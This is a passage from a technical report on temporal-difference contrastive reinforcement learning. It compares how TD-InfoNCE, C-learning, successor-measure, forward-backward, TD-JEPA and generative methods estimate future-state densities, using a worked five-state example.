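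$$q(j\mid s,a)=\frac{\exp f(s,a,x_j)}{\sum_{i=1}^N \exp f(s,a,x_i)}.$$

InfoNCE maximises the average of $\log q(1\mid s,a)$, where $x_1$ comes from $p^\pi(\cdot\mid s,a)$ and the other candidates come from the marginal. By the recursion, a sample from $p^\pi(\cdot\mid s,a)$ is the next state with probability $1-\gamma$ and otherwise a sample from $p^\pi(\cdot\mid s',a')$. The objective therefore splits into a next-state term and a future-state term:

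$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{x_1=s'}\big[\log q(1\mid s,a)\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\,\mathbb{E}_{x_1\sim p^\pi(\cdot\mid s',a')}\big[\log q(1\mid s,a)\big].$$

Recorded transitions are enough for the first term. For the second, importance sampling draws $x_1$ from the marginal and multiplies its contribution by $p^\pi(x_1\mid s',a')/p(x_1)$. (A later alternative avoids weights: Lawson and colleagues sample approximate future states from a learned model and use those as positives in contrastive RL.)

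C-learning has a third term, which labels random states as negatives. TD-InfoNCE doesn't need this term because its softmax denominator already contains the random states, so raising one candidate's probability lowers the others'.

### Why the weights need normalising

In C-learning, $\exp f(s',a',x)$ estimates the density ratio, so it can be used directly as the weight. For a perfect InfoNCE critic, $\exp f(s',a',x)$ equals the density ratio divided by $c(s',a')$, where $c$ can be any positive function.

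Using those raw values as weights would change the discount. The future-state term would have a total weight of $\gamma/c$ instead of $\gamma$, while the next-state term kept its $1-\gamma$. Suppose, in the five-state example, that the critic at B with action "go" has the right proportions but $c=5$, so that $\exp f$ for G is 1 rather than 5. After "short", G then gets a weight of $0.9\times0.2\times1=0.18$ and B gets 0.1. The softmax loss determines only proportions, so the critic would learn probabilities of 0.64 for G and 0.36 for B instead of the correct 0.9 and 0.1. With $c=1/5$, G would get a probability of 0.98. The loss does not fix $c$ at 1, and $c$ can differ between state-action pairs.

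The remedy relies on the density ratio having an average of one over the marginal. Dividing by the average score therefore removes $c$:

$$\frac{p^\pi(x\mid s',a')}{p(x)}=\frac{\exp f^*(s',a',x)}{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(y)}\big[\exp f^*(s',a',y)\big]}.$$

TD-InfoNCE estimates the denominator with the batch average, at the cost of some bias. The result is a self-normalised weight,

$$w(s',a',x_1)=\frac{\exp f(s',a',x_1)}{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\exp f(s',a',x_i)}=N\,q(1\mid s',a').$$

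The weights in a batch average exactly one, and no weight can exceed $N$. As in C-learning, the update treats them as constants. The full objective, to be maximised, is

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{x_1=s'}\big[\log q(1\mid s,a)\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\,\mathbb{E}_{x_1\sim p(x)}\Big[\lfloor w(s',a',x_1)\rfloor_{\mathrm{sg}}\,\log q(1\mid s,a)\Big].$$

The second term has a simpler form. All $N$ of its candidates are random states, so any of them could play the part of $x_1$. Averaging over the $N$ choices cancels the $N$ in the weight and leaves

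$$\gamma\sum_{j=1}^N \lfloor q(j\mid s',a')\rfloor_{\mathrm{sg}}\,\log q(j\mid s,a).$$

This is the negative cross-entropy between two softmaxes over the same random states. Training moves the critic's softmax at the current step towards its softmax at the next step.

### The algorithm as matrices

Take $N$ transitions $(s_i,a_i,s'_i)$ and $N$ random states $x_j$. For a fixed target policy, one critic update goes as follows:

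1. Compute the matrix $F_{\text{next}}[i,j]=f(s_i,a_i,s'_j)$. Its labels are the identity matrix, because the right answer for row $i$ is its own next state. The other transitions' next states serve as negatives.
2. Compute $F_{\text{future}}[i,j]=f(s_i,a_i,x_j)$.
3. Draw an action $a'_i$ from the target policy at each $s'_i$, score the same random states with the target network to get $F_w[i,j]=\bar f(s'_i,a'_i,x_j)$, and take a softmax along each row. These are the labels for $F_{\text{future}}$.
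4. Take a gradient step to reduce

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(F_{\text{next}},\,I\big)+\gamma\,\mathrm{CE}\big(F_{\text{future}},\,\mathrm{softmax}(F_w)\big),$$

where CE applies a softmax to each row of scores and sums the cross-entropy over the columns.

Zheng and colleagues write the labels in the third step as $W=N\cdot\mathrm{softmax}(F_w)$, which are the importance weights. Each row of $W$ sums to $N$, so these labels match the objective only if the cross-entropy averages over the columns. The appendix defines it as a sum, which would weight the future-state term $N$ times too heavily. With $N=256$ and $\gamma=0.99$, that would increase the average look-ahead from 100 steps to about 25,000. Labels of $\mathrm{softmax}(F_w)$, without the factor of $N$, give the intended loss when the cross-entropy is a sum.

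A batch of three transitions from the five-state example, with $\gamma=0.9$, shows the arithmetic. The transitions are "short" from A to B, "long" from A to C, and "go" from B to G. The random states are G, D and B. Suppose the target network is partly trained and gives these exponentiated scores:

| Next state and action | G | D | B | Labels after the softmax (G, D, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, "go" | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 |
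| C | 8 | 8 | 4 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 |
| G | 18 | 1 | 1 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 |

G's raw value is twice as large from C as from B, although B with "go" is better. The factor $c$ causes this mismatch, and the softmax removes $c$.

Now suppose that the critic's exponentiated scores for the current state-action pairs are all 1, except for 2 for B after "short", 2 for G after "long" and 8 for G after "go". Then:

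| Current state and action | Probability of the true next state | Probabilities for G, D, B | Labels for G, D, B | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, "short" | 0.50 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 1.255 |
| A, "long" | 0.25 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | 1.137 |
| B, "go" | 0.80 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.410 |

For "short", the next-state part of the loss is $-\log 0.5=0.693$. The future-state part is $-0.8\log0.25-0.1\log0.25-0.1\log0.5=1.317$. Weighting them by 0.1 and 0.9 gives 1.255.

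The derivative of a cross-entropy with respect to a score is the predicted probability minus the label, so a gradient step raises a score when its label exceeds its predicted probability. After "short", G's score goes up by $0.9\times(0.80-0.25)-0.1\times0.25=0.47$ times the learning rate. In the same units, B's score goes down by 0.31. The next-state term raises it by 0.05 because B is the next state, but the future-state term lowers it by 0.36 because the agent leaves B immediately. D and C go down by 0.135 and 0.025. These changes are in the right direction, since the critic had scored B above G and their true probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9 respectively. The four changes add up to zero because a softmax loss cannot shift the overall level of a row, so that level stays arbitrary.

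Zheng and colleagues scale both learned vectors to unit length, so their inner product lies between −1 and 1. If the method is implemented exactly as described, no exponentiated score in a row can be more than $e^2\approx7.4$ times another, so it couldn't produce the 18-to-1 ratio in the last row of the target network's table. A temperature (a factor that multiplies the scores before the softmax) would lift this limit, but their list of hyperparameters doesn't include one.

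### Separate inputs for the commanded goal and the queried state

C-learning uses a single input for both the commanded goal and the state whose probability it estimates. TD-InfoNCE cannot do this because of its softmax. Self-normalisation works because the ratios for one policy average one over the marginal, but with a single input, each candidate in a row would belong to a different policy. In the five-state example, the probabilities of reaching each state after "short" add up to 1.9 when each is computed for an agent pursuing that state. Dividing by the batch average would therefore make every weight too small by a factor of about 1.9.

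TD-InfoNCE therefore gives the critic both inputs:

$$f(s,a,g,s_+)=\phi(s,a,g)^\top\psi(s_+).$$

Each row of the batch has its own commanded goal $g_i$, fixed across the row. The next action $a'_i$ comes from $\pi(\cdot\mid s'_i,g_i)$, and the labels use $\phi(s'_i,a'_i,g_i)$. All the candidates in a row now belong to one distribution, that of future states under the policy pursuing $g_i$.

The critic can also estimate probabilities that C-learning's cannot. After "short" with G as the commanded goal, it can estimate the probability of reaching G (0.9), of passing through B (0.1) and of ending up in D (0). C-learning can estimate the probability of reaching D only when D is the commanded goal, in which case it is 0.9. Predicting whether an agent's route to one place is likely to pass through another requires estimates for states other than the commanded goal.

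TD-InfoNCE also has a computational advantage over C-learning, which needs a separate next action for every pair of next state and goal. TD-InfoNCE needs only one next action per row, because the queried state does not affect the agent's actions, so it can compute all $N^2$ scores with a single matrix product. The C-learning option in Google Research's contrastive RL code pairs each transition with only one random goal. It computes a full matrix of next-state scores but keeps only the diagonal, and a code comment marks the other entries as meaningless.

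However, the function is harder to learn, because the critic has to predict every state's probability under every command. The policy only uses the entries where $s_+=g$, which are exactly the entries C-learning trains on. If commanded goals and random states come from separate draws in a continuous space, the two almost never coincide in the future-state term. The accuracy of the entries the policy uses then depends heavily on how well the network generalises from nearby ones.

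### Why the policy's objective keeps the denominator

To reach its goal, the policy should choose the action with the highest $p^\pi(g\mid s,a,g)$, the future-state density at the goal while pursuing it. The raw score is an unreliable guide, because $c$ can vary with the action. Zheng and colleagues therefore train the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{s,\,g,\;a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s,g)}\left[\log\frac{\exp f(s,a,g,g)}{\sum_{i=1}^N\exp f(s,a,g,x_i)}\right].$$

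For a perfect critic and a large batch, the fraction equals the density ratio at $g$, divided by $N$. The paper equates the fraction's logarithm with the log density. This leaves out $\log N$ and $\log p(g)$, but neither depends on the action.

The denominator undoes the reversal described earlier. Dividing every exponentiated score for "short" by 3 lowered G's value from 4.5 to 1.5, below the 2.25 for "long". The same division also lowers the average over random states from 1 to 1/3. Dividing 1.5 by 1/3 gives 4.5 again, so "short" ranks above "long".

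In matrix form, the policy loss is another cross-entropy with identity labels. The logit in row $i$ and column $j$ is $\phi(s_i,a_i,g_i)^\top\psi(g_j)$, where $a_i$ is newly sampled from the policy. The other goals in the batch serve as the random states. The gradient passes through $a_i$ to update the policy, while the critic stays fixed.

Monte Carlo contrastive RL handles the same problem by adding the log-sum-exp penalty described earlier to the critic's loss. In Google Research's code, the penalty has a coefficient of 0.01, and the policy maximises the raw score. *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the penalty, alongside a softmax over state-action pairs. The penalty only discourages variation in $c$, whereas the denominator cancels that variation, except for the noise from estimating an average from one batch.

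### The convergence proof

Zheng and colleagues prove convergence for a slightly idealised loss. They work with the normalised critic

$$P(s,a,x)=\frac{p(x)\exp f(s,a,x)}{\sum_y p(y)\exp f(s,a,y)},$$

which is a probability distribution over $x$ whatever the scores are. It is also free of $c$. In the idealised loss, this exact normalisation replaces every batch sum, both in the softmaxes and in the weights. The two terms then combine into a single cross-entropy for each state-action pair, between the target distribution

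$$(1-\gamma)\,p(s'=\cdot\mid s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\big[P(s',a',\cdot)\big]$$

and the critic's distribution $P(s,a,\cdot)$.

A cross-entropy is lowest when the two distributions are equal. The target is a mixture of distributions, with weights that add up to one, so it is itself a distribution, and a table of scores can match it (with a score of minus infinity for any state of probability zero). Minimising the loss exactly therefore gives

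$$P_{\text{new}}(s,a,x)=(1-\gamma)\,p(s'=x\mid s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\big[P_{\text{old}}(s',a',x)\big].$$

Each update again produces a distribution for every state-action pair, so the same argument applies to the next update. Like C-learning's backup, each update is a $\gamma$-contraction (it multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$), so repeated updates converge to $p^\pi$ from any start. The scores $f$ are still determined only up to $\log c(s,a)$.

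In the five-state example, a critic whose scores all start at zero gives every state a probability of 0.2. From the first exact round on, the probability of G after $k$ rounds is $0.9-0.8\times0.9^k$ for "short" and $0.45-0.3\times0.9^k$ for "long":

| Probability of G | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 50 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, "short" | 0.200 | 0.180 | 0.252 | 0.428 | 0.621 | 0.896 | 0.9 |
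| A, "long" | 0.200 | 0.180 | 0.207 | 0.273 | 0.345 | 0.448 | 0.45 |

The probabilities of the five states sum to one in every round, but after $k$ rounds, a share $0.9^k$ of the total probability still comes from the initial guess.

This update is C-learning's backup multiplied by the marginal $p(x)$. For a fixed target policy and the same normalised starting estimates, exact versions of the two algorithms would produce identical estimates in every round. The softmax makes the estimates sum to one at every step, which C-learning does not guarantee. Any practical advantage of either algorithm must come from factors the proofs leave out.

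The proof assumes a table with a separate entry for each combination of inputs, known transition probabilities, a known marginal and exact minimisation in each round. The real algorithm takes gradient steps on a neural network, using sums over a finite batch. Those sums appear inside a logarithm and in the denominator of the weights, so averaging over infinitely many batches of size $N$ still doesn't recover the idealised loss. Zheng and colleagues list this gap among the method's limitations and leave its analysis to future work. It also affects their statement that TD-InfoNCE and Monte Carlo InfoNCE have equal losses at the optimal critic, since that equality generally requires weights with the exact average in the denominator.

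The proof also applies to goal-conditioned policies if the policy for each commanded goal is treated as a separate target policy. Zheng and colleagues add that alternating exact estimation with policy improvement leads to the optimal goal-conditioned policy, by the argument Eysenbach and colleagues used for C-learning. In practice, they alternate single gradient steps on the critic and the policy, without waiting for the estimates to converge.

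### The successor representation as a special case

Long before contrastive learning, Peter Dayan's successor representation (1993) used bootstrapping to estimate the same future-state distribution. It is a table with one row $M(s,a)$ for each state-action pair and one column for each state. After a transition to $s'$, the row moves towards

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{onehot}(s')+\gamma\,M(s',a'),$$

where $\mathrm{onehot}(s')$ has a 1 in the column for $s'$ and 0 elsewhere. For "short" in the example, with the columns in the order A, B, C, D, G, the target is

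$$0.1\times(0,1,0,0,0)+0.9\times(0,0,0,0,1)=(0,\,0.1,\,0,\,0,\,0.9).$$

TD-InfoNCE has the same target as the table if we replace its batch of random states with a list of all states, each appearing once, and store probabilities directly instead of computing them from inner products. Each softmax row is then a full distribution over states. The identity labels give the one-hot vector, and the target network's softmax gives $M(s',a')$.

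It is impossible to list every state when states are camera images, so TD-InfoNCE uses the states in the batch as its columns and draws new ones for every update. This is why Zheng and colleagues call it a nonparametric version of the successor representation.

The connection also shows how to use the critic for rewards that have nothing to do with reaching a goal. With a successor representation, the expected discounted reward from the next step on is proportional to the inner product of $M(s,a)$ with a vector of rewards. The equivalent for TD-InfoNCE is a weighted average over random states:

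$$Q^\pi(s,a)=r(s,a)+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p(x),\;a_x\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[w(s,a,x)\,r(x,a_x)\big].$$

Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for every step it spends in G. The factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is 9, so "short" has a value of $9\times0.9=8.1$ and "long" has a value of $9\times0.45=4.05$. Summing the rewards directly also gives $0.9^2+0.9^3+\dots=8.1$ for "short". If each step in B gave a reward of $-2$, the value of "short" would fall to 6.3, and the critic would not need retraining.

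### Which difference from C-learning matters?

In gridworld experiments, Zheng and colleagues found that TD-InfoNCE predicted future states more accurately than C-learning from the same data. They identify three differences that might explain this. TD-InfoNCE uses a categorical loss (the softmax over candidates) where C-learning uses a binary one, its importance weights are self-normalised, and it gets $N^2$ negative examples from a batch of $N$ transitions, compared with $N$ for C-learning.

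In the TD-InfoNCE paper's ablation, which changes one ingredient at a time, the normalised weights and the extra negatives had little effect, so the paper credits the categorical loss.

The theory would predict the small effect of normalising the weights in C-learning. NCE already fixes the level of the scores, so the average weight in a well-trained classifier is close to one, and dividing by it changes little. TD-InfoNCE may still need normalisation, because its loss leaves the level free. The result for the negatives is more surprising, because a common explanation for the success of softmax losses is that they make more comparisons.

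The argument for the categorical loss depends on ruling out the other listed differences, though, and the list of three is incomplete. The goal-conditioned versions of the two algorithms also differ in whether the commanded goal and the queried state are separate inputs. The ablation also doesn't explain why a softmax should help. Zheng and colleagues suggest that it may provide more learning signal. Another possible reason is that a softmax critic has to learn only the proportions between states. Ma and Collins found that binary losses also require the network to represent the right level for every state-action pair, and a network that can't may distort the proportions to compensate.

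## Which other bootstrapped losses estimate the same quantity?

C-learning and TD-InfoNCE pull the critic towards the same target. Let $r(s,a,x)$ be the estimated density ratio and $\bar r$ a frozen copy of it. The target is

$$T(s,a,x)=(1-\gamma)\,\frac{p(s'=x\mid s,a)}{p(x)}+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s',\,a'\sim\pi}\big[\bar r(s',a',x)\big].$$

Any loss that is lowest at $T$ and that we can estimate from recorded transitions and random states gives another method of the same kind. Squared error is one such loss, and much of the work on successor measures uses it. The successor measure is another name for the future-state distribution, usually without the factor $1-\gamma$. Other methods apply the same recursion to generated states or learned features.

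DICE methods, such as the one in *Primal-Dual Spectral Representation for Off-policy Evaluation* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), estimate a different density ratio from the one in temporal-difference contrastive learning. Their ratio measures how often the target policy visits a state-action pair from the environment's starting states, relative to the dataset. It is useful for evaluating a policy as a whole, but an agent can't use it to work out which action leads to a given goal.

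### Three losses with the same minimum

Samples don't reveal $T$ directly, because it contains two unknown densities. Multiplying it by the marginal removes the difficulty:

$$m(x)=p(x)\,T(s,a,x)=(1-\gamma)\,p(s'=x\mid s,a)+\gamma\,p(x)\,\mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\big[\bar r(s',a',x)\big].$$

To average something over $m$, take the next state with weight $1-\gamma$ and random states with weight $\gamma\bar r$. All three losses combine an average over $m$ (the positives) with an average over $p$ (the negatives). Written as objectives to maximise, they are:

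| Loss | Positives contribute | Negatives contribute | Best ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary log loss (C-learning) | average of $\log\frac{r}{1+r}$ | average of $-\log(1+r)$ | $T$ |
| Categorical log loss (TD-InfoNCE, idealised) | average of $\log r$ | $-\log$ of the average $r$ | $T$ times any factor that doesn't depend on $x$ |
| Squared error | average of $r$ | average of $-\tfrac12 r^2$ | $T$ |

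Setting the derivative with respect to $r$ at a single state $x$ to zero gives each loss's optimum. For the binary loss, $m/r=(m+p)/(1+r)$, so $r=m/p=T$. For squared error, $m=p\,r$, which has the same solution. For the categorical loss, let $Z$ be the average of $r$ over the marginal, and assume that $m$ sums to one, which the self-normalised weights are meant to ensure. Then $m/r=p/Z$, so $r=ZT$, where $Z$ is the free factor $1/c(s,a)$ from before.

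When every combination of inputs has its own table entry, squared error therefore produces the same numbers as C-learning in every round of the five-state example. A neural network can't match every target, and the losses weight the remaining errors differently. A small error $\delta$ in the ratio at $x$ adds about $\tfrac12 p\,\delta^2$ to the squared error, $\tfrac12 p\,\delta^2/(r(1+r))$ to the binary loss and $\tfrac12 p\,\delta^2/r$ to the categorical loss with normalised ratios. After "short", the true ratios are 4.5 for G and 0.5 for B. Squared error weights the same error equally at both states, whereas the binary loss weights it 33 times as heavily at B as at G, and the categorical loss 9 times as heavily. So the log losses penalise large relative errors at unlikely states more heavily than squared error does.

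### Squared error and the reward that vanishes

Ordinary TD learning with squared error on state-goal pairs fails to learn the ratio in continuous spaces. This method draws a transition and a random goal $x$, and gives a reward if the transition lands on $x$. *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values* (Blier, Tallec and Ollivier, 2021) shows why it fails.

If we divide a line into $n$ equally common cells, each cell has a marginal probability of $1/n$, so the density-ratio reward for landing in the goal cell is $n$ (omitting the factor $1-\gamma$). A random goal matches the next state with probability $1/n$, so the average reward is 1 for any $n$, but its variance is $n-1$. With 1,000 cells, on average 999 of every 1,000 updates have no reward and the other has a reward of 1,000. In the continuous limit, the reward is zero with probability one and its variance is infinite.

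The remedy is to stop waiting for a match. A transition earns a reward for exactly one goal, the state it lands on, so an algorithm can evaluate the reward term there every time. In this report's convention, the loss to minimise becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac12\big(r(s,a,x)-\gamma\,\bar r(s',a',x)\big)^2\Big]-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a,s')\big],$$

and a gradient step changes the parameters $\theta$ in proportion to

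$$(1-\gamma)\,\nabla_\theta r(s,a,s')+\big(\gamma\,\bar r(s',a',x)-r(s,a,x)\big)\nabla_\theta r(s,a,x).$$

Blier and colleagues prove that this update has the same expectation as the naive one in discrete spaces, and that its variance stays finite in continuous spaces if the model is smooth and bounded. The next-state terms in C-learning and TD-InfoNCE avoid the vanishing reward in the same way.

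Expanding the square gives three terms that play the same roles as those in C-learning. The next state is a positive example with weight $1-\gamma$. A random state is a positive example with weight $\gamma\bar r$ in the cross term and a negative example in the $\tfrac12r^2$ term.

The successor measure of Blier and colleagues includes the present state and isn't normalised, so it sums to $1/(1-\gamma)$. In a continuous space, the present state contributes a point mass, which a smooth function can't represent. One version of their model therefore omits the present state and learns the rest, which is $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the ratio used here.

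Blier and colleagues also derive other ways to bootstrap. The usual backup attaches a new transition to the front of known paths. A backward version attaches it to the end, and a "Bellman–Newton" version inserts it between two known paths, which roughly doubles their length each time. With exactly known transition probabilities, six Bellman–Newton rounds would bring the value of "short" within 1% of its limit, compared with 45 rounds of the usual backup. With sampled transitions, however, the Bellman–Newton method is more sensitive to noise, and Blier and colleagues call the version for function approximators "numerically fickle".

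### Forward-backward representations

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, build on this estimator and write the ratio as an inner product, $F(s,a,z)^\top B(x)$. The forward vector $F$ summarises what follows an action, and the backward vector $B$ summarises how to reach a state. The extra input $z$ selects a policy, which chooses the action with the highest $F(s,a,z)^\top z$. The loss, with the next state as the positive, is

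$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac12\big(F(s,a,z)^\top B(x)-\gamma\,\bar F(s',a',z)^\top\bar B(x)\big)^2\Big]-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')\big].$$

The last term raises the score of the observed next state. When the square is expanded, $\tfrac12(F^\top B)^2$ pushes the scores of random states towards zero, while the cross term raises them where the frozen model predicts a high ratio one step later. In the original, the positive is the current state-action pair, and the candidates are also state-action pairs. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) derives the loss as a bootstrapped form of least-squares importance fitting, an older regression method for estimating density ratios. Touati and Ollivier mention C-learning as an alternative way to learn the successor measure.

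As in TD-InfoNCE, the policy input and the queried state are separate. To reach a goal $g$, the agent sets $z=B(g)$, and $F(s,a,B(g))^\top B(g)$ estimates the density ratio at $g$ for the policy that pursues $g$. The difference is that the inner product is the ratio itself, whereas in the contrastive methods it is the ratio's logarithm. This makes the critic linear in $B$, so values for any reward function $R$ need only one average over the dataset:

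$$z_R=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[R(x)\,B(x)\big],\qquad Q(s,a)\approx F(s,a,z_R)^\top z_R,$$

up to the constant that depends on the discounting convention. TD-InfoNCE can also evaluate other rewards, but it needs a fresh weighted average over random states for every state-action pair.

A table of inner products of $d$-dimensional vectors has rank at most $d$, while the successor measure has full rank when it includes the present state-action pair. An exact representation therefore needs at least as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs. The five-state example has seven pairs if C, D and G have one action each. Counting only future states, without the present pair, reduces the requirement to four dimensions. With two, $F$ and $B$ could still reproduce the ratios for D and G exactly, but they would lose the brief visits to states B and C. In Touati and Ollivier's experiments, long-range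 behaviour similarly survives while local detail blurs. Zheng and colleagues add in their 2026 analysis that, with too few dimensions, some reward functions lead to arbitrarily large errors in the optimal values.

The forward-backward method is also circular, because the policy depends on $F$ and $F$ has to describe the future of that policy. The contraction proof for C-learning assumed a fixed target policy, and Zheng and colleagues prove that the forward-backward update is not a $\gamma$-contraction. It might still converge, but the standard proof doesn't apply. In a three-state environment, its error in the ratio levelled off at about 0.04 over 100,000 gradient steps. A simplified version, one-step FB, gains stability by fitting the fixed behaviour policy instead, but gives up the off-policy estimate. All its errors fell below about $10^{-7}$. Both runs used exact future-state distributions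 in place of bootstrapped targets, so bootstrapping can't explain the difference.

### Predicting features of the future

Suppose that $B$ is fixed and its features are orthonormal over the marginal, so that $\mathbb{E}_x[B(x)B(x)^\top]$ is the identity matrix. The average of $(F^\top B(x))^2$ over random states is then just $\|F\|^2$, and the forward-backward loss for $F$ reduces, up to a constant, to

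$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\|F(s,a,z)-(1-\gamma)\,B(s')-\gamma\,\bar F(s',a',z)\big\|^2.$$

With the random states removed, the loss is a regression that trains the model to predict the average features of future states, known as successor features. The regression target is computed from the features of the next state and the model's own prediction there.

This is essentially the loss of TD-JEPA, a method for pretraining agents without rewards (Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues, 2025). TD-JEPA leaves out the factor $1-\gamma$, so its predictions are $1/(1-\gamma)$ times as large. The next action comes from the policy being evaluated, so the data can come from any other policy. BYOL-γ, a related method, predicts features under the behaviour policy instead.

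TD-JEPA learns the features as well. One encoder represents the current state and another represents future states, and each has a predictor for the other's features. Such a model could achieve zero loss by mapping every state to zero. Bagatella and colleagues prove that an idealised version, in which the predictors always adapt fully before the encoders change, preserves the spread of the initial features and so cannot collapse. The practical algorithm also has a penalty that keeps the features close to orthonormal. This penalty includes squared inner products between the features of different states in the batch, so TD-JEPA still compares random states, but in its regulariser rather than its prediction loss.

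The output is a vector of average features, and its inner product with the features $\psi(g)$ of a goal is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p^\pi(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[\psi(x)^\top\psi(g)\big].$$

This equals the density ratio only if the features separate $g$ completely from other states. Five orthonormal features can do that in the example. If there are only four, with D and G sharing one, the result for G is 2.25 after both "short" and "long", because a future in G has the same features as a future in D. In general, TD-JEPA provides a smoothed ratio. Bagatella and colleagues prove that its training gradients match those of a low-rank successor-measure loss, but the main theorem assumes orthonormal features, uniformly distributed states and symmetric transitions. The example violates the last assumption, since B leads to G but G never leads back.

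### Generating future states

A model can also learn to generate future states instead of scoring given ones. *Generative Temporal Difference Learning for Infinite-Horizon Prediction* (Janner, Mordatch and Levine, 2020) introduced the γ-model, which generates samples from $p^\pi(\cdot\mid s,a)$. With probability $1-\gamma$, the training target for $(s,a)$ is the recorded next state $s'$. Otherwise, a frozen copy of the model generates the target from $(s',a')$, where $a'$ is drawn from the target policy.

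If a γ-model is trained with cross-entropy, the loss has its minimum at $T$ multiplied by the marginal, which is the same update as in TD-InfoNCE's convergence proof. For bootstrapped states, TD-InfoNCE reweights random states from the dataset, while a γ-model generates new ones and weights them equally. The γ-model therefore needs no importance weights or negatives, but any errors in its samples enter its next training set.

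A trained γ-model predicts distant future states in a single pass, whereas a one-step model must run once per step (*Deep Generative Models for Decision-Making and Control*, 2023). Janner and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, since the errors that compound at test time in a one-step model can compound during training in a γ-model. They built the γ-model both as a generative adversarial network (GAN), which produces samples but no densities, and as a normalising flow, an invertible network whose density at a goal is easy to compute. Lawson and colleagues note that both versions are hard to train at large discount factors.

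*Temporal Difference Flows* (Farebrother, Pirotta et al., 2025) replaces these networks with flow matching. A flow-matching model learns a velocity field that gradually moves a noise sample until it becomes a data sample. Ordinary training draws noise $X_0$ and data $X_1$, picks a point on the line between them and regresses the velocity there towards $X_1-X_0$. The simplest bootstrapped version takes $X_1$ from the γ-model recipe and pairs it with fresh noise. Many lines with different directions can then cross at the same point, which makes the regression target noisy.

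Their preferred loss, TD²-CFM, bootstraps the velocity too. For the future-state part, it starts the frozen model at $(s',a')$ from random noise, stops it partway at a random time $t$, and trains the new model to have the same velocity at that point:

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big\|v_t(X_t\mid s,a)-u_t\big\|^2+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big\|v_t(\hat X_t\mid s,a)-\bar v_t(\hat X_t\mid s',a')\big\|^2.$$

Here $v_t$ is the velocity field, $u_t$ is the ordinary flow-matching target for the recorded next state, $X_t$ is a point on the path to that state, and $\hat X_t$ is the frozen model's unfinished sample. If the losses are minimised exactly, all versions converge to the same result as flow matching on real samples from $\pi$.

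Farebrother and colleagues tested this off-policy, using 10 million transitions from an exploration policy to predict the futures of separately trained policies. With $\gamma=0.99$, the mean squared error of the values on their point-mass maze tasks was 356 for the simplest version, 8.7 for TD²-CFM, and 11.9 for a version that only reuses the noise that generated each sample. This last version takes less compute, but the theory predicts that it works only for straight paths. When the researchers switched to curved paths, its error rose sharply, while that of TD²-CFM hardly changed.

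A flow does define a density. To evaluate it at $g$, run the flow backwards from $g$ to the noise $x_0$ it would have come from, and compute

$$\log p^\pi(g\mid s,a)=\log p_0(x_0)-\int_0^1\nabla\!\cdot v_t(x_t\mid s,a)\,dt,$$

where $p_0$ is the noise density, $x_t$ is the path and $\nabla\cdot v_t$ measures how fast the flow spreads nearby points apart. This is expensive in high dimensions, so implementations estimate the divergence with random probes. Training never fits the density directly, and *Geometric Time Score Estimators* reports that the densities recovered this way are not very effective in practice.

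### Learning how the density changes along a path

Geometric time score estimators, from October 2026, keep the path from noise to data but learn a different function on it. Mix a future state $x$ with Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ to get $y=kx+\sqrt{1-k^2}\,\varepsilon$, so that $k=0$ is pure noise and $k=1$ is the future state. Let $p_k(y\mid s,a)$ be the density of the mixture. The network $u(y,k,s,a)$ learns the time score $\partial_k\log p_k(y\mid s,a)$, the rate at which the log density changes as the noise is removed. Adding up these changes at a fixed goal gives its log density:

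$$\log p_1(g\mid s,a)=\log p_0(g)+\int_0^1 u(g,k,s,a)\,dk.$$

Computing the sum does not require moving a sample along the path. In practice the sum stops slightly before $k=1$, where the targets become very large, so the result is the density of a slightly blurred future state. Performance levelled off at 20 to 30 network evaluations per goal.

The loss again has two terms. The first, with weight $1-\gamma$, fits the network to the known time score of a noisy next state. The second, with weight $\gamma$, fits it to a frozen copy's time score at $(s',a')$, evaluated at a noisy future state. At any point $y$, the best prediction is an average of the two targets, weighted by how often each term samples $y$. This average is correct if the future states are ones that follow $(s',a')$. The implementation instead draws them from a preset mixture of later and random states without reweighting, so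 its fixed point depends on the mixture proportions.

The next action also comes from the dataset, so although these estimators bootstrap, they estimate the behaviour policy's future. Replacing $a'$ would not be enough to estimate another policy's future, because the loss also needs future states from that policy, which require importance weights or a generative model.

| Method | Loss | What it bootstraps | Normalisation | Output | Density at a goal |
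|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-learning | Binary log loss | Weights on random states | Level set by the loss | Density ratio | Yes, relative to the marginal |
| TD-InfoNCE | Categorical log loss | Self-normalised weights on random states | Batch average | Ratio up to a factor | Yes, after dividing by the batch average |
| Successor-measure TD | Squared error on ratios | Ratio at random states | Level set by the loss | Density ratio | Yes, relative to the marginal |
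| Forward-backward | Squared error on ratios | Inner product at random states | Level set by the loss | Two vectors | Yes, as a low-rank ratio |
| TD-JEPA | Squared error on features | Predicted features | Orthonormality penalty | Average future features | Only a smoothed ratio |
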